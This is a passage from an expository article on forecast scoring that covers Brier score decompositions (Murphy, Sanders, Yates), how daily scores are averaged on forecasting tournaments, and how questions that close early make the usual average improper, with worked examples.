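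The rival says 80% five times, and four of those events happen; 40% ten times, and four happen; and 0% five times, and none happen. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet they score 0.16, the same as the original forecaster's. Uncertainty is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so if two forecasters have equal scores, the one with more resolution must be worse calibrated by the same amount. Readers who take the probabilities at face value have no reason, on the Brier score, to prefer either forecaster, but those who can correct the forecasts for miscalibration should prefer the original forecaster, who would then score 0.15.

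Yates imagines two stock analysts who only ever give a 20% or 70% chance that prices will rise. Prices rise 20% of the time when Analyst A says 20%, and 70% of the time when A says 70%. They always rise when Analyst B says 20%, and never when B says 70%. Yates argues that a smart investor should prefer B and do the opposite of what B's forecasts suggest. If both analysts use their two forecasts equally often, A's half-scale score is 0.185 and B's is 0.565. B's score is much worse because the Brier score compares the stated probabilities with the outcomes, and an investor who took B's probabilities literally would lose money. Resolution doesn't depend on whether forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster who is certain and always wrong has the maximum resolution. Resolution measures what a reader could extract from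 the forecasts after noticing how they relate to outcomes.

Yates complained that psychologists studied calibration almost exclusively, although in some fields resolution matters more. The meteorologist Frederick Sanders had found, in years of weather forecasts, that miscalibration usually made up only a small part of the score. Forecasts four days ahead were worse than those one day ahead mainly because they had less resolution. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, found the same pattern in economics, using a version of the formula that also covers forecasts of quantities. Forecasts of US inflation and growth showed no sign of miscalibration, but those for the next quarter were much worse than those for the current one because they had less resolution.

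The uncertainty term helps compare forecasters who have seen different cases. In another of Yates's examples, one doctor scores 0.13 on patients of whom 10% have a disease, and another scores 0.23 on patients of whom 45% have it. Stating the base rate for every patient would have scored 0.09 in the first group and 0.2475 in the second, so the first doctor did worse than a constant forecast and the second did better, even though the first had the better score.

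*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which applies Murphy's formula to an AI model's forecasts on prediction markets, correctly calls the uncertainty term "irreducible", but enough resolution can cancel it completely, as in the last row of the table. Murphy's formula does not show how much more resolution a forecaster could have achieved. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives the example of an event with a 90% chance in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the other half. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25 on the half scale, while one who distinguishes the two kinds of case would average 0.09. The difference of 0.16 comes from information that the first forecaster did not use. Murphy's three terms for that forecaster would be the same as for someone who said 50% for every coin toss, where there was no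 information to use.

### More than two outcomes

With several outcomes, a group consists of all the cases that received the same full list of probabilities. Write $f_{kj}$ for the probability on outcome $j$ in group $k$, $\bar o_{kj}$ for the frequency of that outcome in the group, and $\bar o_j$ for its frequency overall. On the full scale,

$$BS = \sum_j \bar o_j(1-\bar o_j) - \sum_k w_k\sum_j(\bar o_{kj}-\bar o_j)^2 + \sum_k w_k\sum_j(f_{kj}-\bar o_{kj})^2 .$$

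With two outcomes, each term is twice its half-scale value, so the twenty forecasts give $0.48 - 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.32$.

Calibration is stricter when a question has more than two possible outcomes. Of all the football matches for which an entrant forecasts 50% win, 30% draw and 20% loss, half must end in a win, 30% in a draw and 20% in a loss. Resin's study uses a weaker test that checks each outcome's probabilities separately. DeGroot and Fienberg add that a forecaster who is calibrated about rain may no longer be calibrated once "rain" is split into two or more outcomes.

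### Calibration plus refinement

Sanders had already divided the score into two parts in 1963. His version stops after the first step of the derivation:

$$BS = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k)}_{\text{refinement}} .$$

For the twenty forecasts this is $0.01 + 0.15$. The second term is uncertainty minus resolution, and lower is better. Sanders called this whole term "resolution", which can confuse readers of older papers. DeGroot and Fienberg call it *refinement*.

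Murphy's formula shows how much a forecaster improved on the base rate, while the two-part version shows how mixed the outcomes still are within the groups of forecasts. The refinement term is the score that remains after perfect recalibration, and it reaches zero only if the event either always happens or never happens within each group.

Refinement can also be used to compare calibrated forecasters without choosing a scoring rule. In DeGroot and Fienberg's definition, one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another if adding random noise to the first one's forecasts could reproduce the second one's, but not the reverse. For example, suppose a forecaster says 70% half of the time and 10% the other half, and is right about both frequencies. If a random quarter of the cases in each group were moved to the other group, the event would happen in 55% of one group and 25% of the other.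 A calibrated forecaster who says 55% and 25% is therefore less refined, and every strictly proper scoring rule ranks that forecaster lower.

Often neither forecaster is more refined, and the choice of scoring rule can decide which one ranks higher. Suppose an event happens half of the time and two forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The first is certain in a fifth of cases, split evenly between "yes" and "no", and says 50% in the rest. The second says 25% in half of the cases and 75% in the other half. The second has the better half-scale Brier score (0.188 against 0.200), but the first has the better log penalty (0.555 against 0.562) because the log score gives more credit for justified certainty. Both have zero miscalibration, so the rankings differ only because the two rules weight the forecasters' information differently.

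### Every proper score divides this way

The log score also divides into its own uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration terms. DeGroot and Fienberg prove the two-part division for any strictly proper score on yes/no questions. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves the three-part version for any finite number of outcomes.

The proof follows the same steps as Murphy's formula. Let $s(f,q)$ be the average score of a forecast $f$ when the outcomes occur with frequencies $q$, with lower scores better. Because the score is proper, the penalty for a wrong forecast,

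$$d(f,q) = s(f,q) - s(q,q) ,$$

is never negative. The average score in group $k$ is then $s(\bar o_k,\bar o_k) + d(f_k,\bar o_k)$, which is the two-part version.

Now suppose that someone forecasts the base rate $\bar o$ in every group. The average score depends only on the overall frequencies, so it is $s(\bar o,\bar o)$. Recalibrating group $k$ would improve on the base rate there by $d(\bar o,\bar o_k)$. Putting these together gives

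$$\text{score} = s(\bar o,\bar o) - \sum_k w_k\,d(\bar o,\bar o_k) + \sum_k w_k\,d(f_k,\bar o_k) .$$

For the half-scale Brier score, $s(q,q)$ is $q(1-q)$ and $d(f,q)$ is $(f-q)^2$, which gives Murphy's formula again. Under the log score, the twenty forecasts have an average penalty of 0.500, which equals the uncertainty (0.673) minus the resolution (0.205) plus the miscalibration (0.032). Siegert notes that the Brier score is special because its terms are squared distances on the reliability diagram.

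This division requires a proper scoring rule. Suppose the forecaster had said 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%, and was scored by absolute error, which is improper. The average error would have been 0.20, and recalibrating the forecasts to 70% and 10% would have raised it to 0.30. The miscalibration term would therefore be −0.10, which rewards exaggeration.

### Yates's covariance version

Murphy's formula needs forecasts that repeat. If all twenty forecasts had been different, each would be a group of one with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. The formula would then credit the forecaster with perfect resolution and attribute the whole score to miscalibration. Analysts usually sort similar forecasts into bins to avoid this, which brings errors of its own. Yates's version needs no groups:

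$$BS = \mathrm{Var}(o) + \mathrm{Var}(f) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,o) + (\bar f-\bar o)^2 .$$

The variance of the outcomes is Murphy's uncertainty. The covariance measures whether the forecaster gave higher probabilities to events that happened, and equals the uncertainty times the gap between the average forecast for those events and the average for the rest. In the example these averages are 72.5% and 35%, so the covariance is $0.24 \times 0.375 = 0.09$. The last term is the square of the overall bias. The forecasts average 50% and the event happened 40% of the time, so this term is 0.01. The variance of the forecasts is 0.09, and the total is $0.24 + 0.09 - 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.16$.

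Here the bias accounts for all of the miscalibration, and subtracting ten percentage points from every forecast would remove it. Murphy's formula doesn't separate this bias from overconfidence. If the events forecast at 80% and 20% had happened 70% and 30% of the time, the forecasts would have been too extreme at both ends, with the same miscalibration of 0.01 but no overall bias. The covariance also shows whether the forecasts rise or fall with the outcomes, which Murphy's resolution doesn't. Swapping the 80% and 20% forecasts changes the covariance from 0.09 to −0.09 but leaves the resolution the same.

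Yates tried the method on 38 people at two Michigan universities who forecast 20 college basketball games. Home teams won 65% of the games, so saying 65% every time would have scored 0.2275 on the half scale. Only nine people did better. On average, the 38 people's probabilities for a home win were almost 14 percentage points too low, and only 7 points higher for home teams that won than for those that lost. One person near the middle of the ranking scored 0.2434, of which 0.0225 came from a bias of 15 percentage points. Raising every forecast by 15 points would have lowered that score to 0.2209, which is better than the constant forecast.

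The variance of the forecasts is harder to interpret. It adds to the score, but a forecaster can reduce it to zero only by giving the same forecast every time, which also removes the covariance. Yates therefore counts as excess only the variance beyond the minimum needed for a given covariance, and suggests that this excess reflects reactions to irrelevant information. That interpretation is too harsh on forecasters with incomplete information, because even after perfect recalibration, 0.056 of the forecast variance of 0.09 in the example counts as excess, although replacing each forecast value with another could not improve the score.

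Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, rewrites the formula as three terms that can't be negative. With $\sigma$ for standard deviation and $\rho$ for the correlation between forecasts and outcomes,

$$BS = (\sigma_f-\sigma_o)^2 + 2\sigma_f\sigma_o(1-\rho) + (\bar f-\bar o)^2 .$$

A perfect score requires forecasts that vary as much as the outcomes, correlate perfectly with them and have no bias. Hebling Vieira infers that forecasters should match the variability of the outcomes while keeping the correlation as high as possible, but this is bad advice for anyone without perfect foresight. Changing the forecasts in the example from 80% and 20% to 99% and 1% would match the variability almost exactly and leave the correlation unchanged, but it would worsen the score from 0.16 to 0.196.

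Murphy's and Yates's formulas are designed for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Merkle and Hartman warn that they do not easily apply to tournaments that mix topics and let forecasters update their forecasts.

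## Averaging the score over the days a question is open

A tournament question can stay open for months, and forecasters may revise their forecasts several times before it resolves. To get one score for the whole sequence, organisers usually score the forecast that stood on each day and average those scores.

### Days first, then questions

ACE did this in two steps, as Merkle and Hartman describe. The organisers gave each competitor a Brier score for every day a question was open, and averaged those scores to get one number for the question. They then averaged the numbers for all the questions. If there are $J$ questions, question $j$ is open for $n_j$ days, and $BS_{ij}$ is the score on day $i$ of that question, the overall score is

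$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} BS_{ij} .$$

Every question counts equally, so each day of question $j$ has a weight of $1/(J\,n_j)$, and one day of a ten-day question counts twenty times as much as one day of a 200-day question. If a competitor averages 0.30 on the ten-day question and 0.10 on the 200-day one, on the half scale, ACE's method gives 0.20. Pooling all 210 days would give 0.11, because 200 of them come from the longer question.

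Some contests let long questions count for more. Cleaning the Glass' *Predict Scoring FAQ* describes a contest on a basketball statistics site that adds up each day's lead or deficit against the crowd instead of averaging, so forecasters gain or lose more on longer questions. Under ACE's rule, a day of neglect hurts a forecaster's score twenty times as much on the ten-day question as on the longer one, so a competitor short of time should usually look at the short questions first.

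Each day's score is an ordinary Brier score, so under daily averaging forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe that day. Metaculus compares the days of a long question to separate questions, and points out that this argument works only if each day's weight is fixed in advance. Questions that can close early don't meet this condition.

### Forecasts that stand until replaced

ACE's competitors had to submit forecasts every day, but volunteers on a public website won't, so most sites *carry forward* each forecast, counting it again every day until the forecaster replaces it. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* (Lewis, 2020) describes how this works on Good Judgment Open, where someone who says 52% on Monday and does nothing more is also counted as forecasting 52% on Tuesday and Wednesday.

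Suppose a question is open for nine days. A forecaster says 80% on the first day, switches to 40% after six days, and the event doesn't happen. On the half scale, the first six days score 0.64 each and the last three score 0.16 each, so the average is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.64 + 3 \times 0.16}{9} = 0.48 .$$

Without the update, the score would have been 0.64. A forecast of 40% throughout would have scored 0.16, so a late correction recovers only part of the loss.

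Sites differ in how they score the days before someone's first forecast. Good Judgment Open gives no score for those days and averages over the rest. Metaculus gives them a score of zero, which on its scales means no better than chance or no better than the other forecasters, and includes them in the average. It also weights each forecast by exactly how long it stands, so one that stands for an hour counts a twenty-fourth as much as one that stands for a day. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting programme that has since closed, counted only the last forecast of each day, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. An evening update therefore replaced the morning's forecast.

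### What an update earns

A stale forecast costs as much as a deliberate misreport. Suppose the standing forecast is $f$ and news has changed the forecaster's belief to $p$. Each remaining day then carries an expected penalty of $(p-f)^2$ on the half scale, which an update removes. Nothing can change the days that have already passed. With a share $s$ of the question's days left, updating therefore improves the expected score on the question by

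$$s\,(p-f)^2 .$$

If the forecaster would have come back later anyway, $s$ covers only the days until then.

Halfway through a question, a 5-point update improves the question's score by $0.5 \times 0.05^2 = 0.00125$, and a 30-point update improves it by $0.5 \times 0.3^2 = 0.045$, which is 36 times as much. In a tournament with 100 questions, the 5-point update improves the overall average by about 0.00001, so a forecaster who finds updating a chore has almost no reason to make it.

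Small changes matter more when they accumulate. Suppose a forecaster's belief falls by one percentage point a day for four weeks. If the forecaster never updates, the forecast is off by 27 points on the last day, and the average penalty for staleness over the four weeks is 0.0248 on the half scale. Updating once a week cuts this to 0.0013. Daily updating would remove the penalty entirely, but weekly updating removes 95% of it with a seventh as many updates.

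A forecaster who weighs the effort against the reward would therefore wait until the gap is large enough. If an update must improve the score by at least 0.002 to be worth the effort, the gap must reach about 4.5 percentage points at the start of a question and 14 points when a tenth of the time is left. Such forecasters' standing forecasts are slightly out of date nearly all the time, and more so towards the end. The scoring rule is still proper, because forecasters who update do best by entering their honest probability, but the reward may be too small to make them update.

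Forecasters also don't know how far the news will move their forecast until they read it. A well-calibrated forecaster's current forecast is the average of the forecasts they might hold after reading, so the expected reward for checking is $s$ times the variance of the updated forecast. At the same $s$, the expected reward for checking a court ruling that will move a probability from 50% to either 10% or 90% is 64 times that for checking a poll that will move it to either 45% or 55%.

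The RAND initiative let people quit a question, after which it stopped scoring them on it. Quitting can help only those who would otherwise stop updating their forecasts. Given what a forecaster believes today, an honest forecast has an expected score at least as good as that of any of their earlier forecasts, and forecasting should get easier on later days. Staying therefore improves the expected average of anyone who keeps updating.

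### When the uncertainty clears

The average score depends partly on when the answer becomes clear, which even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who updates every day cannot control. For example, two questions are each open for 100 days, and court rulings settle the first after 10 days and the second after 90. The forecaster says 50% until each ruling and is certain and right from then on. On the half scale, the average is 0.025 for the first question and 0.225 for the second, which is nine times as high even though the forecaster showed the same skill on both.

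The expected score on a given day is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the beliefs that a well-informed person might hold by then. The expected score falls as information arrives. If it falls steadily from 0.25 to zero over the life of a question, the daily average is 0.125. A tournament in which most answers become clear weeks before the closing date will produce better scores than one whose questions stay uncertain until the last day, even if the opening probabilities and the forecasters are the same.

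This also rewards waiting on sites that ignore the days before a forecaster's first forecast. On the question where uncertainty falls steadily, a forecaster who starts at the halfway point and updates daily averages 0.0625 instead of 0.125, because they skip the more uncertain half. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) object to the usual research measure for this reason in *Individual foresight*. Of the 22 studies of geopolitical forecasting they list, 19 average over only the days a forecaster was active. The other three fill in the missing days with the average score of the people who did forecast.

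### Judgement or diligence

Lewis's post started an argument about what the daily average measures. Lewis thought that carry-forward rewards some "grinding", such as trimming a forecast regularly as a deadline approaches, but called the effect minor. A commenter thought the problem was severe. If Alice updates her election forecast every day from the latest polls and Bob updates his once a month, then on most days the site compares Alice's fresh forecast with one that Bob made weeks ago. The commenter therefore saw no sense in comparing their averages.

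The best argument on this side is that an employer hiring a forecaster needs to know how good Bob's answer will be when someone asks for it. If Bob merely lacked the motivation to log in, a salary would fix that, and his tournament score would have understated his ability.

The size of the effect depends on how fast beliefs change. Suppose Alice and Bob have equally good judgement, and that news typically moves the right probability by two points a day in an unpredictable direction. Bob's monthly visits then worsen his average score by about 0.006 on the half scale. Updating every day but always being 7.6 percentage points out would worsen it by the same amount, so you can't tell from the average alone which he did.

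Alice's defenders replied that noticing a new poll is part of forecasting, and that anyone who looks at the site on a random day should trust her number more, because hers is current. One of them argued that stale opinions are a serious problem outside tournaments too. Someone asking whether a new disease is airborne may have to choose between a review of the evidence from several months ago, an expert's opinion from two weeks ago, a prediction market that closed last week and a single forecaster's view today. This commenter had climbed the Metaculus leaderboard in the spring of 2020 by updating several times a week, and slipped after cutting back to once every three to six weeks. They felt their intuition for probabilities had improved in the meantime, but accepted that in one real sense they had become a worse forecaster.

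Another commenter tried to prove that how often someone forecasts makes no difference to their score. Suppose Bob makes one forecast, on a day chosen at random. Good Judgment Open scores him only from that day on, and his score is the same every day, so his average is the score of that one forecast. Averaged over all the days he might have picked, this is what he would have scored by forecasting every day.

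The calculation is correct, but it depends on the rule about missing days. Bob's score worsens because his forecast goes stale, but improves because he skips the early days, when the question was hardest. In this set-up the two effects cancel. If Bob instead makes his one forecast on the opening day, only the staleness affects his score. On the question where uncertainty falls steadily, he then averages 0.25 and Alice averages 0.125. The commenter later conceded that the argument weakens near the closing date, but still expected little difference between weekly and daily updating on a question that lasts a year. That seems right for ordinary news. With moves of two points a day, updating weekly instead of daily worsens the score by only 0.0012.

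The commenter also suggested that active forecasters differ mainly in when they update, which tends to be just after something has happened. If so, comparing the forecasts people actually entered would also favour active forecasters, since their forecasts would more often reflect the latest news.

Forecasters can improve their average score by updating even when there is no news. In another example from the comments on Lewis's post, an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year. One forecaster says 20% and never updates. Another starts too high, at 30%, but lowers the forecast in proportion to the time left. The commenter guessed, without checking, that the second would overtake the first if the event didn't happen. The guess is correct, since the second forecaster averages 0.03 on the half scale and the first averages 0.04. Most people would call the second forecaster's updating diligence,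 since it requires only keeping track of the date.

By the end, the two sides disagreed less about the score than about how to use it. The commenter who had raised the problem accepted that Alice is the better forecaster for people who will keep reading both forecasters on the same site, under the same incentives. The daily average is a good measure for that purpose because it scores the forecasts those readers will see. It is a poor guide to whom to hire or whose reasoning to copy. One reader of *Superforecasting* had taken its advice on frequent updating to mean that people who forecast every day make better forecasts on Sundays than people who forecast only on Sundays. A better daily average is no evidence of that, because the Sunday forecasters lose points from Monday to Saturday.

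### Scoring one moment, or only shared days

Organisers who want to measure judgement separately from diligence can score everyone at the same moment. Metaculus offers "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at a specified time. By default this is when the site reveals the community's combined forecast, so nobody can score well by copying it. Forecasters need to be up to date only at that moment, and starting early or returning often earns nothing extra. But they have no reason to update afterwards, so spot scores are a bad choice for a site whose users want current probabilities. Spot scores also don't remove staleness completely, because someone who forecast a month before the scoring time is competing with someone who forecast an hour before.

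A spot score discards less evidence than it seems to, because a hundred daily scores on one question all depend on the same outcome. Together they provide much less evidence about a forecaster than single scores on a hundred questions would.

The commenter who introduced Alice and Bob proposed comparing them only on days when both had entered a new forecast, so that their information would be about equally fresh. But such days are rare. Another commenter said people on Good Judgment Open average between one and two forecasts per question, so two people who answered the same question may never have forecast on the same day. The first commenter also considered dividing the calendar into periods and picking one forecast at random from each, but later added that forecasters could game this.

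Another suggestion was to let people submit a forecast that changes over time. Someone could enter 30% today with an instruction to lower it steadily to zero by the deadline. This would remove the reward for lowering forecasts by hand as the deadline approaches, so people would need to update only when something had changed.

### Rewarding an early start

Schuler and colleagues went the other way and tried to make the score depend more on timing. Their first attempt was the Quality Score, which Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, proposed for the software behind Good Judgment Open. It is a weighted average of the daily full-scale Brier scores. Day $t$ gets a weight of $\sqrt{t}$, so that errors count for more as the answer gets closer and information becomes easier to find:

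$$QS = \frac{\sum_t \sqrt{t}\; BS_t}{\sum_t \sqrt{t}} .$$

Any day without a forecast scores 2, the worst possible result.

They illustrate it with four people and a question that is open for two days and resolves "yes". The last column uses the rule that Schuler and colleagues adopted in 2025, which gives day $t$ a weight of $t$ and scores a missing day as 0.5, the same as a forecast of 50%. All scores are on the full scale.

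| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Average over active days | Quality Score (2020) | Time-weighted score (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 75% | 75% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Person 2 | none | 75% | 0.125 | 0.902 | 0.250 |
| Person 3 | 25% | 25% | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Person 4 | none | 25% | 1.125 | 1.487 | 0.917 |

The ordinary average gives Person 1 and Person 2 the same score, although Person 1 made the same good forecast a day earlier. The Quality Score ranks the four people in the order intended in the 2020 note. The note's argument for ranking Person 3 above Person 4 is that a bad forecast is more forgivable when less information is available. But Person 3 made the same error as Person 4 on the second day, and was also wrong on the first day, when Person 4 gave no forecast.

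Person 3 comes out ahead only because the Quality Score treats a missing forecast as worse than a bad one. Since no forecast can score worse than 2, entering anything is at least as good as entering nothing. Someone with no opinion should therefore enter 50% on every question the moment it opens, which improves the score for each day from 2 to 0.5. The authors welcome the pressure to forecast early, but it can easily outweigh accuracy. A forecaster who joins a 100-day question at the halfway point and puts 90% on the right answer scores about 1.01, while someone who enters 50% on the first day and never updates it scores 0.50.

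The 2025 version removes most of this problem. A missing day now scores the same as a forecast of 50%, so an uninformative forecast earns nothing and people gain by starting as soon as they can do better than chance. However, Person 4 now ranks above Person 3, which reverses the order defended in the earlier note. Filling the gaps with the crowd's average score, as three of the earlier studies did, gives a weaker incentive to start early. The crowd's forecasts improve as information arrives, so people can benefit from waiting until they think they know more than the crowd.

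The increasing weights also raise the reward for late updates. With half of a long question left, the remaining days carry about three quarters of the weight instead of half, so a 30-point update earns 0.0675 on the half scale instead of 0.045. Schuler and colleagues consider the objection that early accuracy is worth more because people often have to make decisions early. They answer that early forecasts help consistently only if they come from skill, and that someone who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky. That may be a good reason to weight late days when looking for talented forecasters, but it does not help an organiser who needs good probabilities at the start.

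To test the scores, they simulated tournaments in which 200 forecasters of known skill answered ten questions, each open for 90 days. On average, every score that counted missing days tracked skill better than the score that ignored them, and three of the time-weighted versions did so most consistently. However, the simulation assumed that skilled forecasters start earlier. Without the links between skill and the forecasters' other traits, including how late they started, the time-weighted scores lost their advantage. The result therefore supports counting missing days only where late starters are worse forecasters rather than just busier.

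They also applied the scores to forecasts by 9,694 people on 498 Good Judgment Project questions, which were open for 112 days on average. The three main ways of counting missing days gave nearly the same results, with standardised associations between 0.94 and 1.00. Their associations with the average over active days were much weaker, between 0.63 and 0.69. In practice, whether missing days are counted matters far more than how steeply the weights rise.

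How missing days are scored can change the conclusions of an experiment. The project had randomly assigned some people to training in probability or to teams. Both groups did slightly better on the average over active days, but showed no clear advantage on any score that counted missing days. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and team meetings may have delayed people's first forecasts.

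They recommend the version with weights proportional to $t$, partly because it gave teams of superforecasters the largest lead. That lead is weak evidence that the score measures judgement. Superforecasters earned their title in the same tournament, and if they were also unusually active, any score that penalises absence would favour them.

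## Questions that can close early

Many tournament questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, such as whether a prime minister will leave office before the end of April. A question like this closes with "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it can close with "no" only at the deadline.

An honest forecast on such a question should usually fall while nothing happens, because less time is left for the event. If the risk is steady and the probability was $p_0$ at the start, then after a share $s$ of the period has passed without the event, the probability is

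$$1-(1-p_0)^{1-s} .$$

If the event hasn't happened, a forecast that starts at 66% should fall to 42% by the halfway point and to 10% when a tenth of the time is left. Forecasters who don't know how large the risk is should lower their forecasts faster, since each week without the event is also evidence that the risk was small. The main exceptions are events that tend to happen just before a deadline, such as budget deals, and cases where news raises the risk.

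A well-calibrated forecaster expects their forecast either to fall in many small steps or to jump suddenly to 100%, and on average the two balance. This decline therefore doesn't mean that the early forecasts were too high.

### How the outcome changes the weights

ACE averaged each competitor's daily scores over the days a question was open. Good Judgment Open and other sites built by the software company Cultivate Labs do the same. If a question is due to run for 100 days, the first ten days make up the whole average if the event happens on day 10, but only a tenth of it if the event never happens. Those days count ten times as much when the answer is "yes", so forecasters gain by leaning towards "yes" early.

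Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that this average is not proper. The simplest case is an event that can happen only in the first part of the period. Let $q$ be the true probability that it happens and $w$ the first part's share of the full period. The forecaster reports $f$ during the first part and, if the event has not happened, zero afterwards.

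If the event happens, the question closes at the end of the first part and the average on the half scale is $(1-f)^2$. If it doesn't, the forecaster scores $f^2$ for a share $w$ of the days and zero for the rest, so the average is $wf^2$. The expected score is

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)\,w f^2 .$$

It is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where $q(1-f) = (1-q)wf$. The best report is therefore

$$f = \frac{q}{q+(1-q)w} .$$

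Unless $q$ is 0 or 1, the best report equals $q$ only when $w=1$, which means the question can't close early. Its odds are the honest odds divided by $w$. The log score has the same best report, so switching to it wouldn't help. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't help either, because a forecaster can't change the crowd's score.

In Sempere and Lawsen's main example, a question runs for a year, and the event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time and no chance after that. $w$ is therefore 2/52, and the best report is 74%. Someone who reports 74% expects a score of 0.026 on the half scale, while someone who honestly reports 10% expects 0.081, about three times as much.

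Sempere and Lawsen's most extreme example contains an error. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, they give the best report as 99.86%, which they say forecasters would round up to 100% because Cultivate's sites accept only whole percentages. With $q = 0.01$ and $w = 1/730$, the formula gives 88%. The printed figure comes from entering 1 for the probability instead of 0.01. The question would have to run for about 54 years for the best report to round up to 100%. They are still right that a short enough first interval can push the best report as close to 100% as one likes.

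If the question is worded the other way round, the distortion reverses. Someone who is 90% sure that a prime minister will survive the next two weeks, after which the danger is over, should report 26% on a year-long question about whether the prime minister will stay in office. Some questions can close early with either answer. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, give the example of whether a particular person will succeed a company's chief executive. The candidate could get the job at any time, but could also die or lose it to someone else, so it isn't obvious whether a forecaster should report a higher or lower probability than they believe.

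### When the risk is spread over many days

Most events don't have all their risk in one short interval. For any single day, let $p$ be the forecaster's belief, $a$ the average weight the day will have if the event happens, and $b$ its weight if it doesn't. The same algebra gives a best report of

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b} ,$$

which is honest only if $a=b$, except when the forecaster is certain. Hoga and Lehmann cite a lemma that Dennis Lindley published in 1982, which shows that weights that depend on the outcome distort any strictly proper score, not just Brier's.

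Suppose a question is due to run for 100 days and the event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly across those days. The table shows the honest forecast and the report with the best expected score, assuming the event has not happened yet.

| Day | Honest forecast | Best report when averaging over open days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 56% |
| 11 | 18% | 36% |
| 26 | 16% | 26% |
| 51 | 11% | 15% |
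| 76 | 6% | 7% |

The distortion is largest at the start, because an early "yes" would mean that only a few days determine the question's whole score, and it then fades. Following the right-hand column improves the expected score from about 0.155 to 0.140 on the half scale, a much smaller gain than in the two-week example.

Sempere and Lawsen also give a five-day example in which the event has a 25% chance of happening at noon each day, with four chances in all. They compare honest forecasts of 68%, 58%, 44% and 25% with extremized forecasts of 75%, 65%, 35% and 20%. On the half scale, averaging over the open days gives the extremized forecasts a better expected score (0.182) than the honest ones (0.193). With a proper version of the average, the honest forecasts score better, at 0.154 against 0.160. The published scores for the extremized forecasts correspond to an opening forecast of 80%,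 not the printed 75%. With 75%, they would be 0.185 and 0.158, and the order would stay the same in both cases.

All of the gain comes from the first two days, when extremizing raises the forecasts. On the third and fourth days it lowers them, which makes the expected score worse under both methods. The best reports would have been 84%, 68%, 48% and 25%, none of which is below the honest forecast. So the flawed average rewards overstating the chance that the event will happen, and it rewards extremizing only when that raises the forecast.

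### Fixing the weights in advance

Metaculus avoids the problem by always averaging over the question's originally scheduled period. If a question resolves early, the remaining days score zero and still count in the average. The site calls this *score truncation*. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) announced an overhaul that addressed "a concern with how early resolutions are treated".

Metaculus gives the example of a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" early but "no" only in 2030. It explains that without truncation, forecasters could game the question by predicting close to 100% at first and lowering their forecasts later.

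To see why truncation restores propriety, suppose the question is due to run for $n$ days, so that each has a weight of $1/n$ whatever happens. If it is still open on a given day and the forecaster's belief is $p$, that day adds an expected

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[p(1-p)+(f-p)^2\right]$$

to the half-scale average, which is lowest when $f=p$. After the question closes, every remaining day adds zero regardless of what the forecaster reported. Honest reports are therefore best on every day. In the two-week example, the opening weeks now have the weight $w$ under both outcomes, so $w$ multiplies the whole expected score and doesn't affect which report is best.

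A score of zero is neutral on Metaculus's own scales, but on the Brier scale it means a perfect forecast. Suppose someone says 20% on a 100-day question and the event happens on day 10. On the half scale, they score 0.64 on each of the first ten days and zero on the other ninety, which averages to 0.064. That is better than the 0.09 they would get for putting 70% on the right answer throughout a question that ran to its deadline. Everyone who forecast on the question gets the same zeros, so their ranking on it doesn't change. But a tournament with many early closings will have lower average scores, and forecasters who are judged on their raw average and can choose their questions will want the ones that are likely to close early.

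The constant doesn't have to be zero. Scoring the closed days at 0.25, the half-scale score for a 50% forecast, keeps the rule proper and gives this forecaster 0.289. If the site subtracts the crowd's score from everyone's, a score of zero means the forecaster did as well as the crowd, as it does on one of Metaculus's scales.

Questions that close early also count for less, which surprised new Metaculus users so often that the site added an explanation. Sempere and Lawsen report the confusion, but the lower weight also reduces the reward for predicting that an event will happen. In the two-week example, if the event happens, someone who said 90% beats someone who said 10% by 0.80 on the half scale when the site averages over open days, but by only 0.03 with fixed weights.

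How days are weighted matters when nearly all the danger is at the start. Sempere and Lawsen imagine a question, opened at the beginning of the Cuban missile crisis, about whether there would be a nuclear exchange in the next two years. Averaging over open days would have encouraged forecasters to overstate the probability just when people most needed good forecasts. Fixed and equal weights would have made honest forecasting the best strategy but offered almost no reward for careful work in the first two weeks. An organiser could give those weeks more weight, provided they set the weights before the question opens. Asking a separate two-week question would also work.

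Another option is to score a long question in shorter periods. The RAND Forecasting Initiative did this for some questions about "the next six months", scoring each month's forecasts separately. Shorter periods limit how much an early closing can inflate the weight of one day, but they don't remove the problem.

Organisers can reintroduce the problem by publishing a leaderboard before the deadlines have passed. If questions can close early only with "yes", every question that has resolved by then has resolved "yes", so the leaderboard favours forecasters who gave "yes" too high a probability. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show that this bias can be severe. They simulated forecasts of when 10,000 products would fail and scored them by adding up the half-scale Brier score over every possible deadline, measured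 in months.

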